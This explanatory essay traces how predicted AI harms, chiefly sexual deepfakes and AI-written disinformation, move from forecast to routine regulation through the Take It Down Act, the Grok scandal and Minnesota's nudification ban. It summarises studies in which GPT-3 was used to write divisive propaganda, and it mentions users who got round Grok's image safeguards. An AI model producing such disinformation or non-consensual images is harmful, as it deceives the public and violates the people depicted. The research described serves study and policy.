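# How Predicted AI Harms Become Routine Regulatory Business

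## What does it mean for a predicted AI harm to become routine?

For years, researchers and journalists have published forecasts of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. Some concern catastrophe, meaning mass death or the lasting loss of human control. Others concern smaller harms, such as fake sexual pictures of real people, machine-written propaganda, or users who suffer harm after long conversations with a chatbot. Some of these smaller harms have since occurred, and government offices and courts now deal with them routinely.

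A menu on the website of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) illustrates how ordinary a predicted AI harm can become. The FTC is the US agency that protects consumers and polices unfair competition; it can investigate and sue companies but cannot bring criminal charges. The menu, headed "Take action", has links for reporting identity theft and for joining the Do Not Call registry, a list of telephone numbers that telemarketers must not call. Between them is a newer link, "Report Take It Down violations", named after the Take It Down Act. The act is a US law against non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person, genuine or AI-made, that someone shares without that person's consent. The AI-made images are a kind of deepfake, which is an image, video or voice recording that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not.

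The same menu appears at the top of the FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), a notice for a December 2026 event. The agency wrote the notice for librarians, whom it calls "a trusted source for information in your community". The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a September consumer alert, covers cases where a platform has done nothing 48 hours after a victim asked for removal. Other FTC alerts from that year warn about scam QR codes in car parks and callers who threaten people with arrest for missing jury duty.

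A harm is routine when an institution handles it by standing procedure, with a named office, a form, a deadline and a penalty. For intimate images in the United States, the office is the FTC, the form is on a dedicated website, the deadline is 48 hours, and the FTC can seek fines from a platform that ignores it. Because the definition covers only procedure, a routine harm may be rare or common, and it can still be getting worse.

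Two more terms recur throughout this history. Ofcom is the British regulator for broadcasting, telephone and postal services. Since the Online Safety Act of 2023, it also enforces the duties of websites and apps to protect their users. A language model, the kind of program that chatbots run on, learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it write text of its own.

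### Five stages and their markers

It helps to divide the history of such a harm into five stages, each with a marker that an outsider can look up and date.

| Stage | Marker |
|---|---|
| Forecast | A published warning |
| First cases | A documented victim |
| Public scandal | Sustained national news coverage |
| Assignment to a responsible body | A statute or ruling that names who must act |
| Routine handling | A standing complaint process |

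This order is a way to organize events, and not every harm follows it. A legislature may name a regulator before most people have heard of the harm, and some harms never get past their first cases. The dates at the top of the table matter most because they show whether the warning came before the first documented victim. If it came after, its author was reporting a harm and perhaps predicting its growth, which is a lesser feat than foreseeing the harm itself. The marker for scandal is the least precise, because "sustained" has no natural threshold. One front-page article is too little, while weeks of reporting by several national outlets is plainly enough.

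Assignment and routine handling are separate steps, and years can pass between a law and a working complaint form. Open Oregon's sociology textbook *Constructing a Social Problem* similarly separates policy making from the "social problems work" that follows, when institutions have to carry out the policy. In its example, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, but schools still had to be integrated.

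### Who owns a problem

Sociologists have long asked why some troubles end up with a public office in charge of them and others do not. In *The Culture of Public Problems*, a study of drinking and driving in the United States, Joseph Gusfield (1981) used "ownership" to mean the power to define a problem in public, so that others turn to the owner for the facts and the remedy. He also distinguished causal responsibility, which concerns what brought the harm about, from political responsibility, which concerns who must now do something and may fall on someone who caused nothing.

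A crash on the way home from a bar has many causes, including alcohol, the road, the design of the car and the lack of a late bus. American researchers and policymakers focused on the driver. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later appraisal of Gusfield's book, describes the result as a "drama of individualism" with the "killer drunk" at its centre, which leaves out institutions and physical surroundings. Gusfield saw this focus as a political and ethical choice that the facts about accidents did not require.

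When discussing regulators, a narrower definition of ownership is more useful. A body owns a harm if others expect it to act and blame it when it does not. This is close to what Gusfield calls political responsibility. His wider point still applies to AI, because it suggests that people will dispute the cause of a harm before any office takes charge of it. A fake nude has at least three possible culprits: the person who made it, the firm that supplied the software and the platform that hosted it. The FTC's alert tells victims how to report a platform, so that complaint process does not reach the software firm, though other laws may. Gusfield's account also suggests that companies will favour explanations that treat the individual user as the cause.

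Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, describe how ownership of issues raised by new technologies tends to settle in technical agencies. Agency officials decide in scientific terms, with input mainly from industry and scientists. A controversy can push the matter into Congress, where many more groups get a hearing and ethical arguments count for more. Once politicians have adopted a temporary solution, they find the technical detail beyond them and delegate it back to an agency. If AI harms follow this path, a scandal should draw political attention for a time, with agencies handling the harms more quietly before and after it.

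### Competition for attention

Before any of that can happen, people have to notice the harm. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, films and charitable foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can take on at one time, because newspapers have limited space and committees have limited days for hearings. Individuals have limits too, including how much compassion they can spare.

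*The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Maratea, 2008) summarises the model's principles for how problems are selected. A claim has a better chance if it is dramatic, if its advocates can keep it fresh without tiring the audience, if political and economic interests adopt it, if it suits how the arena works, and if it touches a wider cultural worry. *Political prioritization and the competing definitions of adolescent pregnancy in Kenya* (Onono, Rutherford and colleagues, 2020) also lists institutional rhythms such as election cycles. Success in one arena tends to spread to others.

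The amount of damage is deliberately left off that list. Shaimaa and Bialous (2023) explain in *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States* that, under the model, a problem's success is not strongly correlated with how many people it hurts or how badly it hurts them.

Nisbet and Huge illustrate the competition with the case of StarLink, a genetically modified maize that US regulators had approved only as animal feed. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that it was getting into human food. He sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them, and he took the result to a reporter at the *Washington Post*. Recalls followed across the food industry, and the developer lost an estimated $100 million. Press attention to plant biotechnology reached a record but stayed modest compared with other news, partly because the story broke during a close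 presidential race and then had to compete with the disputed vote count in Florida. Regulation changed incrementally at most.

Forecasters are at a greater disadvantage than Bohlen was, because they have no physical evidence like his taco shells. Maratea notes that claims do better when they "piggyback" on dramatic real events. Climate scientists' warnings, for instance, got little public attention until the extreme heat and drought of the summer of 1988. The internet has eased the shortage of space for claims, but attention is still scarce. Maratea found that blogs gave outsiders more room to make claims, but readers and journalists concentrated on a few well-known blogs.

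AI harms have the advantage that AI is already in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp rise in coverage of AI. But AI harms compete with one another for attention. On this model, a harm with an identifiable victim and an upsetting picture should be assigned to a responsible body sooner than a larger harm spread thinly over many people, and harms to elections should get the most attention in election years. If so, the order in which governments take up AI harms is poor evidence of which are worst. This is still a prediction, and testing it would require a measure of damage that does not depend on publicity, which nobody has for many AI harms.

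### What remains when attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology*, by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades in an "issue-attention cycle". In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists but alarms only some experts or interest groups. Then a dramatic event brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", and the public believes that a solution is near. Next people realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest declines as they grow discouraged or bored, and a newer problem replaces it. In the post-problem stage, attention returns only in brief bursts, but the institutions founded during the period of enthusiasm almost always persist. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Washington set up for the "War on Poverty" and which outlived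 the public's interest in poverty.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These problems tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Many AI harms seem to meet the first two conditions. For example, few people are targeted with fake nudes, while a great many enjoy the image software and social media that make them possible.

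For an AI harm, Downs would predict that a complaint form remains after the scandal fades, with the underlying problem largely unsolved. His model is less useful for the forecast stage, because he assumed that the bad condition exists before the public notices it and is usually far worse at that point than later. A forecast is made before there is any condition to observe, and when a technology is still spreading, the harm may well grow after the scandal.

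Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the claim about institutions. They coded 2,071 events in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In five areas where they could compare activity before and after a peak, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. They also compared the peaks with Gallup polls on the most important problem facing the country. In seven of the twelve areas the polls covered, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. In the remaining area, social welfare, organisational activity peaked first.

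This supports Downs, though less firmly than the average suggests. Transportation, one of the five areas, had about 20 events per decade before its peak and 22 per decade after it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, hardly changed, and Peters and Hogwood left it out of their list of clear rises. Many of the later events were "successions", in which one organisation replaced another with a similar task. The office that first takes charge of an AI harm may therefore not remain responsible for it.

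Other researchers have found limits to the cycle. *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species* (2025) describes a discovery that set off no such cycle in the news, and cites work suggesting that very broad topics, such as climate change, can stay on the agenda indefinitely. Nisbet and Huge report a more basic criticism, that Downs never said what drives the cycle and overlooked competing issues. Downs would expect interest in an AI harm to fall as people learn what the remedy costs. Hilgartner and Bosk differ somewhat, in that they would expect it to fall when a newer problem appears, whatever the remedy costs.

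### What a forecast can claim

These theories explain who gets heard. They do not tell anyone whether the person who raised the alarm was right, and that question has no single answer, because a forecast can make several claims at once:

- that a harm will occur
- when it will occur
- how widely
- how severely
- who the victims will be

Forecasters often leave out the last of these. Suppose a researcher writes in 2019 that by 2022 criminals will be using cloned voices to rob banks, thousands of times a year, for millions of dollars a time. Instead, in 2023 fraudsters start to telephone pensioners in the voices of their grandchildren, thousands of times a year, for a few thousand dollars a time. The researcher was right that the harm would occur and about how widespread it would be, but she was a year early, greatly overestimated the severity, and was wrong about the victims. People could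 quote her accurately and still disagree about whether her forecast was right, depending on which parts they chose.

Her mistake about the victims would also have sent the warning to banking regulators, when the office that needed it was one that takes consumer complaints. In Gusfield's terms, she had assigned political responsibility to the wrong office.

An author who made no claim on one of the five points gets neither credit nor blame for it. Many forecasts also lack a resolution criterion, a statement fixed in advance of exactly what would make them right or wrong. An undated warning that something "could" happen can never be proved wrong, so its author earns little credit if it comes true. Sceptics make the same kinds of claims. Someone who writes that a danger is overblown has usually said something about how widely or severely it will strike, and events can prove that person wrong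 too.

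## How did sexual deepfakes become a matter of takedown requests?

The first sexual deepfakes appeared before the best-known warning about them. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses on the performers' bodies, and the username became the word for the technique. The technology site Motherboard broke the story that December, reporting on a video that put Gal Gadot's face on a porn performer's body. Other people were soon making their own videos.

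The software trained a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, on hundreds of pictures each of the actress and the performer. One part of the network reduced any face to a compact description of its expression and angle. A second part rebuilt the actress's face from that description, and a third rebuilt the performer's. To make the swap, the user fed in the performer's face frame by frame and had the second part rebuild it as the actress's. The process required a good graphics card and many hours of computing. It also required many pictures from different angles, so film stars were the easiest targets.

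### Which warning people heard

In the summer of 2018 two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, circulated a draft of *Deep Fakes*, which the *California Law Review* published the next year. *Deep Fakes* warns of both sexual exploitation and political sabotage. It opens with a political example, a doctored photograph of Emma González, who became a prominent campaigner for gun control after surviving the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The fake went viral, along with posts debunking it.

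Motherboard had reported real cases of sexual deepfakes more than six months before Chesney and Citron wrote about them, so the two were describing an existing harm and correctly warning that it would spread. Their warning about political deepfakes was closer to a forecast, and it was the one that newspapers and Congress took up.

Nieman Lab's *What should newsrooms do about deepfakes?* (2019) collects some of the headlines. The *New York Times* ran "Deepfakes Are Coming. We Can No Longer Believe What We See", and the *Washington Post* reported that researchers trying to detect the videos felt outgunned. US Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska promoted a bill against the technology, which he said kept "the intelligence community up at night".

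Russell Brandom objected to this in "Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem", an article for The Verge that Mind Matters (2019) discussed that June. More than a year after the Reddit videos, he wrote, the troll campaigns exposed by Facebook and Twitter had not produced a single deepfake. He thought the real damage came from pornography, especially for ordinary women singled out by harassers. Most coverage had treated this as an "embarrassing sideshow". Brandom therefore wanted the law to focus on individual harassers and their targets, and he opposed Sasse's general ban. He was right about who was getting hurt, but legislators later went well beyond his remedy and also targeted platforms and software makers.

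A count from that autumn supported him. Deeptrace, which developed deepfake-detection software, found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent of them as non-consensual pornography. This was strong evidence of what people were mostly using the technique for. The count did not measure how many people watched each video or how much harm it did, and one convincing political fake could matter more than a thousand obscure videos.

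The first state laws, also from 2019, covered sexual and election deepfakes more evenly than the headlines did. Virginia extended its criminal law on non-consensual intimate imagery to fakes. Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to influence the result. California passed one law of each kind, and its law on pornography let victims sue. So the neglect that Brandom complained of was worse in the press and in Washington than in the states.

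### One photograph is enough

Nudification tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, removed most of the work of making a sexual deepfake. An image model trained on large numbers of nude photographs fills in what the clothes cover. The body is a guess based on general patterns, but it can look real. The user no longer has to know anything about software and needs only one picture of the target. Film stars had been convenient targets because there was so much footage of them, but users can now make these images of a classmate or neighbour.

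In February 2026 three women told a committee of the Minnesota House that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them. Jessica Guistolise testified that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had targeted more than 80 other women. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped to identify and notify the other victims. Their testimony appears in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing in defence of the state's ban on nudification tools. It also quotes an account of schoolboys in several states who made fake nudes of girls in their classes from pictures of events such as proms. Some passed the images round in the lunchroom or on the school bus.

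RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told the committee that 16 nudification websites had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. That figure indicates demand, but it can't be used to work out the number of victims. RAINN also said that 96 per cent of manipulated images in 2023 were non-consensual, sexually explicit and of women. Deeptrace found the same percentage among videos in 2019. RAINN's figure is weak evidence that the proportion held steady, because it may be Deeptrace's figure repeated with a later date.

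Famous women also remained targets. Fake nudes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in 2024 (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026), and the city of San Francisco sued 16 "undressing" websites. The Swift case was probably the moment of public scandal for sexual deepfakes in the United States, if there was one. In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, drama helps a problem win public attention. A world-famous victim supplied that drama, and a federal bill followed within months. The timing fits the model but doesn't show that the Swift case produced the bill, and fake nudes in schools were also in the news.

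### How the Take It Down Act works

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas first introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. First Lady Melania Trump championed it, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Its criminal ban applied at once, but companies had a year to prepare for the duty it places on platforms.

The criminal ban applies to people who post images. According to TechSpot's summary, publishing a sexually explicit digital forgery of an identifiable adult is a federal crime if three conditions hold: the adult did not consent, the image is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher either meant to cause harm or did cause it. A person who makes a fake nude of an adult and shows it to nobody therefore has not committed this crime. The authorities can also confiscate property used to commit the crime, including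 website addresses.

The duty on platforms creates the takedown request. It covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users, and also those that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists what a valid request must contain:

- a signature, which may be electronic, from the person in the image or someone authorised to act for them
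- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual
- contact details

The list does not require a victim to prove that the image is fake or to name the person who made it. This matters because, according to testimony in Minnesota, more than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is. Without a suspect, a prosecution cannot go far, but a victim can still request a takedown by giving only the image's location.

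The low bar also puts lawful speech at risk. Someone could sign such a statement about a news photograph they merely dislike, and the platform would have two days to decide. Because the act penalizes platforms for failing to remove an image but not for removing one by mistake, a cautious company will tend to remove the picture.

The 48-hour deadline applies to the image and to any identical copies that the platform knows of. The platform must make "reasonable efforts" to find those copies, and Orrick notes that nobody is sure what the phrase means. Platforms usually search for copies with a hash, a short code computed from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone crops the picture or alters a single pixel. Orrick suggests that companies consider perceptual hashing, which can detect altered copies. The word "identical" doesn't seem to require this, so a platform that does the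 minimum might leave a cropped version online until the victim files another request.

The FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation from a platform that fails in these duties, because the act treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive business practices. Congress thus gave enforcement to an existing consumer agency, which could use powers it already had. The FTC (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a confirmation number and send the victim updates on its status, which are ordinary customer service practices.

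### Grok in the year of grace

Platforms still had almost five months to prepare when the largest scandal over such images broke. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot and image generator available on X. In late December 2025, X users gained a feature that let them edit a picture with Grok and post the result with one click. Many used it to show real women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or underwear, or to undress them further.

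RAINN later gave Minnesota legislators the results of a study of the first 11 days. The researchers estimated that about 65 per cent of the images from the new tool were photorealistic and sexualised, or some 3 million images at a rate of 190 a minute. An estimated 23,000 of them seemed to show children. "Sexualised" is a wider class than "nude", since much of the outcry was about swimwear. But even if only one in a hundred of the 3 million was a realistic nude of a real person, a single tool made 30,000 of them in less than two weeks.

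After a worldwide backlash, xAI announced in January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such edits in places where they are illegal (Levy and Ortutay 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*). The company thus imposed the first limits on the images itself, before any regulator had ruled.

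Ofcom opened a formal case against X on 12 January 2026. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) sets out the issues, including whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected British users from intimate image abuse. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

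The case was still open when Ofcom last reported on it, on 14 October. By then its staff had found that, in some circumstances, accounts without proof of age could reach pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. This fault was not directly related to Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. Nine months after the scandal, it had not issued even a provisional decision on the matter that prompted the case. The European Commission opened its own case in January under the EU's Digital Services Act.

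Ofcom is slow partly because it has to decide whether a company's whole system for assessing and reducing risk met its legal duties. That takes months of evidence, and the company has a right to reply. A takedown law avoids that question by dealing with one image at a time, which a moderator can judge in minutes.

Meanwhile, victims sued xAI. The Minnesota filing lists a class action by five children, two suits by families in Arkansas and one by a British member of parliament. The company also began to sue users who it alleges got round Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Gusfield's work would lead one to expect this kind of dispute over causes.

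### Enforcement begins

The platforms' year of preparation ended on 19 May 2026. About a week earlier, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened its complaint website, which also takes reports of platforms that offer no way to request a takedown.

The next day the FTC (2026) announced warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It accused them of failing to give people a way to request the removal of fake nudes from their sites, rather than of making the images, which is their business. The FTC (2026) told each company that it appeared to be a covered platform in breach of the act and gave it 48 hours to make contact about a plan to comply, but added that this was not a formal determination. A nudification site could therefore fix the fault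 described in the letter by adding a removal form and honouring the requests. The platform duty was designed for sites that host images and is poorly suited to companies that make the software.

Prosecutors moved faster than the FTC against people who post and host the images. Orrick reports that the US Attorney's office for the Eastern District of New York announced the arrest of two people under the act. In June the Justice Department seized two website addresses, CFake.com and SOCFake.com, in what prosecutors called the first domain seizure under the law. According to TechSpot, French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, along with 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month. The women included heads of state, journalists and athletes, and visitors could browse by tags such as "rape" and "degradation". In the site's terms, any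 celebrity who complained was asked why she felt disadvantaged when almost every other famous woman was there too.

Authorities closed CFake using the act's criminal provisions, not in response to a victim's takedown request. Italian police alerted the Americans and shared evidence with France, where officers arrested a man in Nice on suspicion of being one of the site's administrators. A site that exists to publish such images is unlikely to comply with takedown requests.

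The FTC, by contrast, appears not to have brought a case against any platform under the act by early December 2026. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, and the threat of a fine may be enough to make large companies comply. Until there is a case, nobody knows how a court will interpret "reasonable efforts", or how the FTC will count violations when one image has a thousand copies.

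### Banning the tool

By the time anyone can request a takedown, the image has been published and others have probably seen it. Some legislators have therefore turned to the software. Texas took a cautious approach in 2025. Levy and Ortutay write that its law makes the owner of a website or app liable to the person in a nudified image if the owner knew that the person had not consented, or did not remove the image promptly after learning of it. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported in May that amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, would ban nudification apps from December 2026. The ban's effect depends on how it defines these apps. If it covered only apps built for nudification, it would not apply to a general image generator such as Grok.

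Minnesota went further than Texas. Its law, which the governor signed on 7 May 2026, bars companies from letting people use technology to "nudify" a picture. An image counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. The vote on the law was 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law was to take effect.

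xAI accepts that a state may forbid people to distribute fake nudes without consent, but argues that Minnesota's law covers much more than that and so violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech under the US Constitution. The law has no exception for a person who consents, or even for one who edits her own photograph. It also has none for art, medicine or political satire, and xAI gives the example of a male politician redrawn as a shirtless strongman. xAI says the legal definition of an intimate part includes areas that people routinely show in public. A company that forbids nudification and works hard to prevent it is still liable when a user succeeds.

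Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, reaches a similar view, though he has no sympathy for xAI. He bases his argument on a Minnesota precedent. In 2020 the state's supreme court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law that restricts speech because of its content to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The older law met that test because it was narrow. It applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent, and it had seven exemptions, for purposes such as medicine, journalism and education. Masnick points out that the new law drops the consent and intent limits the court relied on.

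Minnesota mainly replies that the law regulates a tool rather than content. It argues that Grok's ability to undress people is a function xAI can switch off, and that the company expresses nothing by offering it. A court should therefore apply intermediate scrutiny, which allows a law to restrict some speech incidentally if it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The state adds that people lose little under the law. A consenting adult can still take a nude photograph. A satirist can still draw the shirtless politician or make him in Photoshop, because the law exempts work that depends on substantial human skill and because an obvious parody would not fool a reasonable person.

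The state also argues that narrower laws come too late, because the image injures a person's dignity as soon as the software makes it, even if only the user who asked for it ever sees it. It compares relying on takedowns to setting out buckets in a flooding room when one could stop the leak. xAI said that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material. The company offered those figures as proof of its diligence, but the state cites them as proof that the existing laws have not worked.

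The state's best argument is about timing, a problem no takedown law can solve. Its argument about consent is weaker. The fact that an adult could take a real nude photograph does not explain why the state must forbid her to edit one, and an exception for proven consent would have done victims little harm. Much of the state's evidence also concerns children, and sexual images of children are already illegal, so it does less to justify a rule about adults. The state also overstates the 2020 precedent. It cites that case for the claim that non-consensual sexual images have no constitutional protection, but in the passage Masnick quotes, the court declined to create a new category of unprotected speech and upheld the law on the narrower ground that it was carefully drawn.

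No court has yet decided these questions. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. MPR News (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. Five days later, Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported that he had refused again. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the appeal continues, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). While that order stands, a Minnesotan who finds a fake nude of herself online can still file a federal takedown request and rely on the state's older laws against the people who spread such images, but the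 ban on the software that made it is not in force.

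## What became of the predicted flood of AI disinformation?

Fake political videos alarmed Congress in 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, raised a similar alarm about text when it announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. The model, trained on 8 million web pages, could continue a short opening for a page or more in coherent English. But it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

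OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, lists four malicious uses of its new language model: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (fraud by deceptive message). The company therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the training data. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same model.

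OpenAI made a modest forecast. It wrote that new technologies were reducing the cost of fake content and disinformation campaigns, but did not say when the campaigns would come, how big they would be or whether anyone would believe them.

Many specialists thought even this was too much. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote the next day that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. The press was more excited. That August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some saw the decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

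### Nine months of watching

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that its staff and outside partners could look for misuse of each version before a larger one came out. The February version had 124 million parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

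*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, describes how staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 and attributed this to the news coverage in February. They found nobody writing code to misuse it, and the people in these discussions seemed to know little about machine learning. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

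This kind of monitoring can catch amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals in the same way, and that they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Their finding is good evidence that forum trolls were not using the model in 2019, but it provides very little evidence about intelligence services.

The decision to withhold GPT-2 does not explain much of the quiet either. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show it could be done. So for the last few months of the staged release, a skilled abuser could have downloaded a similar model from someone else.

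The partners' tests suggested that GPT-2's text was good enough to misuse. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. In one group, 72 per cent found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced consistent propaganda for each cause.

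Solaiman and colleagues thought the obstacle was inconvenience, since getting reliable results still took skill and supervision. They predicted that an easy public interface would eventually let unskilled people misuse such models, and called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict. They also pointed out that social media companies catch covert campaigns largely through metadata, such as many accounts sharing one internet address, which better writing does not hide.

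### GPT-3 takes the troll's job

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In 2021 Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova tested it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Their study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, set GPT-3 six tasks from the work of a disinformation agency. These included writing varied posts that pushed a single theme, such as climate change denial, inventing conspiracy stories, and writing posts to turn social groups against each other.

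Rewriting a news article with a slant was too hard for GPT-3 at first. The researchers solved this by dividing the work. GPT-3 reduced the article to a list of statements, the researchers twisted them, and GPT-3 wrote a new article from the twisted statements.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-3's writing could change opinions. Survey participants read five short messages against US sanctions on China, written by GPT-3 and selected by humans. Afterwards, 40 per cent opposed sanctions, compared with 22 per cent of a control group, according to a press account that CSET hosts. Messages in favour of sanctions had much less effect, and the researchers could not explain the difference. This is a large effect for five short messages, but the researchers supplied the audience. As Lohn said, a troll factory also has to create fake accounts and spread its material. He expected automation to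 reduce the number of writers a troll factory needed.

His point helps separate three quantities that people often confuse: how much AI content someone produces, how many people it reaches, and how much it changes their beliefs. OpenAI's warning in 2019 was about production. A model that writes very cheaply will increase production, but people may never read its output, or may read it and not be convinced.

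### Two elections without a flood

Almost no consequential political deepfakes appeared during the 2020 US election. The best-known doctored clip of the period was a 2019 video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, slowed with ordinary editing software, which made her seem to slur her words.

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and broadcasting services, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law already restricted automated calls with artificial or prerecorded voices. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising the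 number they came from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

The FCC could act so quickly because robocalls were already a routine harm, with rules, tip lines and penalties. It only had to decide that the existing rules covered cloned voices. No comparable agency would have handled a fake video of Biden on social media.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that Kramer could have hired an impersonator, since the call was a fixed recording. Their essay covers all 78 cases on *WIRED* magazine's list of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed his words and had a clone of his own voice read them out. In another, Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders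 to protect themselves from the government.

Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams and 35 were political. For each case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for instance by paying an actor or a video editor. The estimate never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the misinformation it recorded about the US election.

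The argument from cost is persuasive for a single fake but much less so for large numbers of them. A campaign can easily afford $300 for one video, but a thousand different videos would cost $300,000, and OpenAI's concern in 2019 was about deception "at scale". The list also records only cases that somebody noticed. Researchers at Brookings wrote that their own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the US election. A Purdue University team whose count included posts by ordinary users had found just under 500 since 2017, and the Brookings researchers thought even this was nowhere near representative. The lists do establish that few AI fakes became well known.

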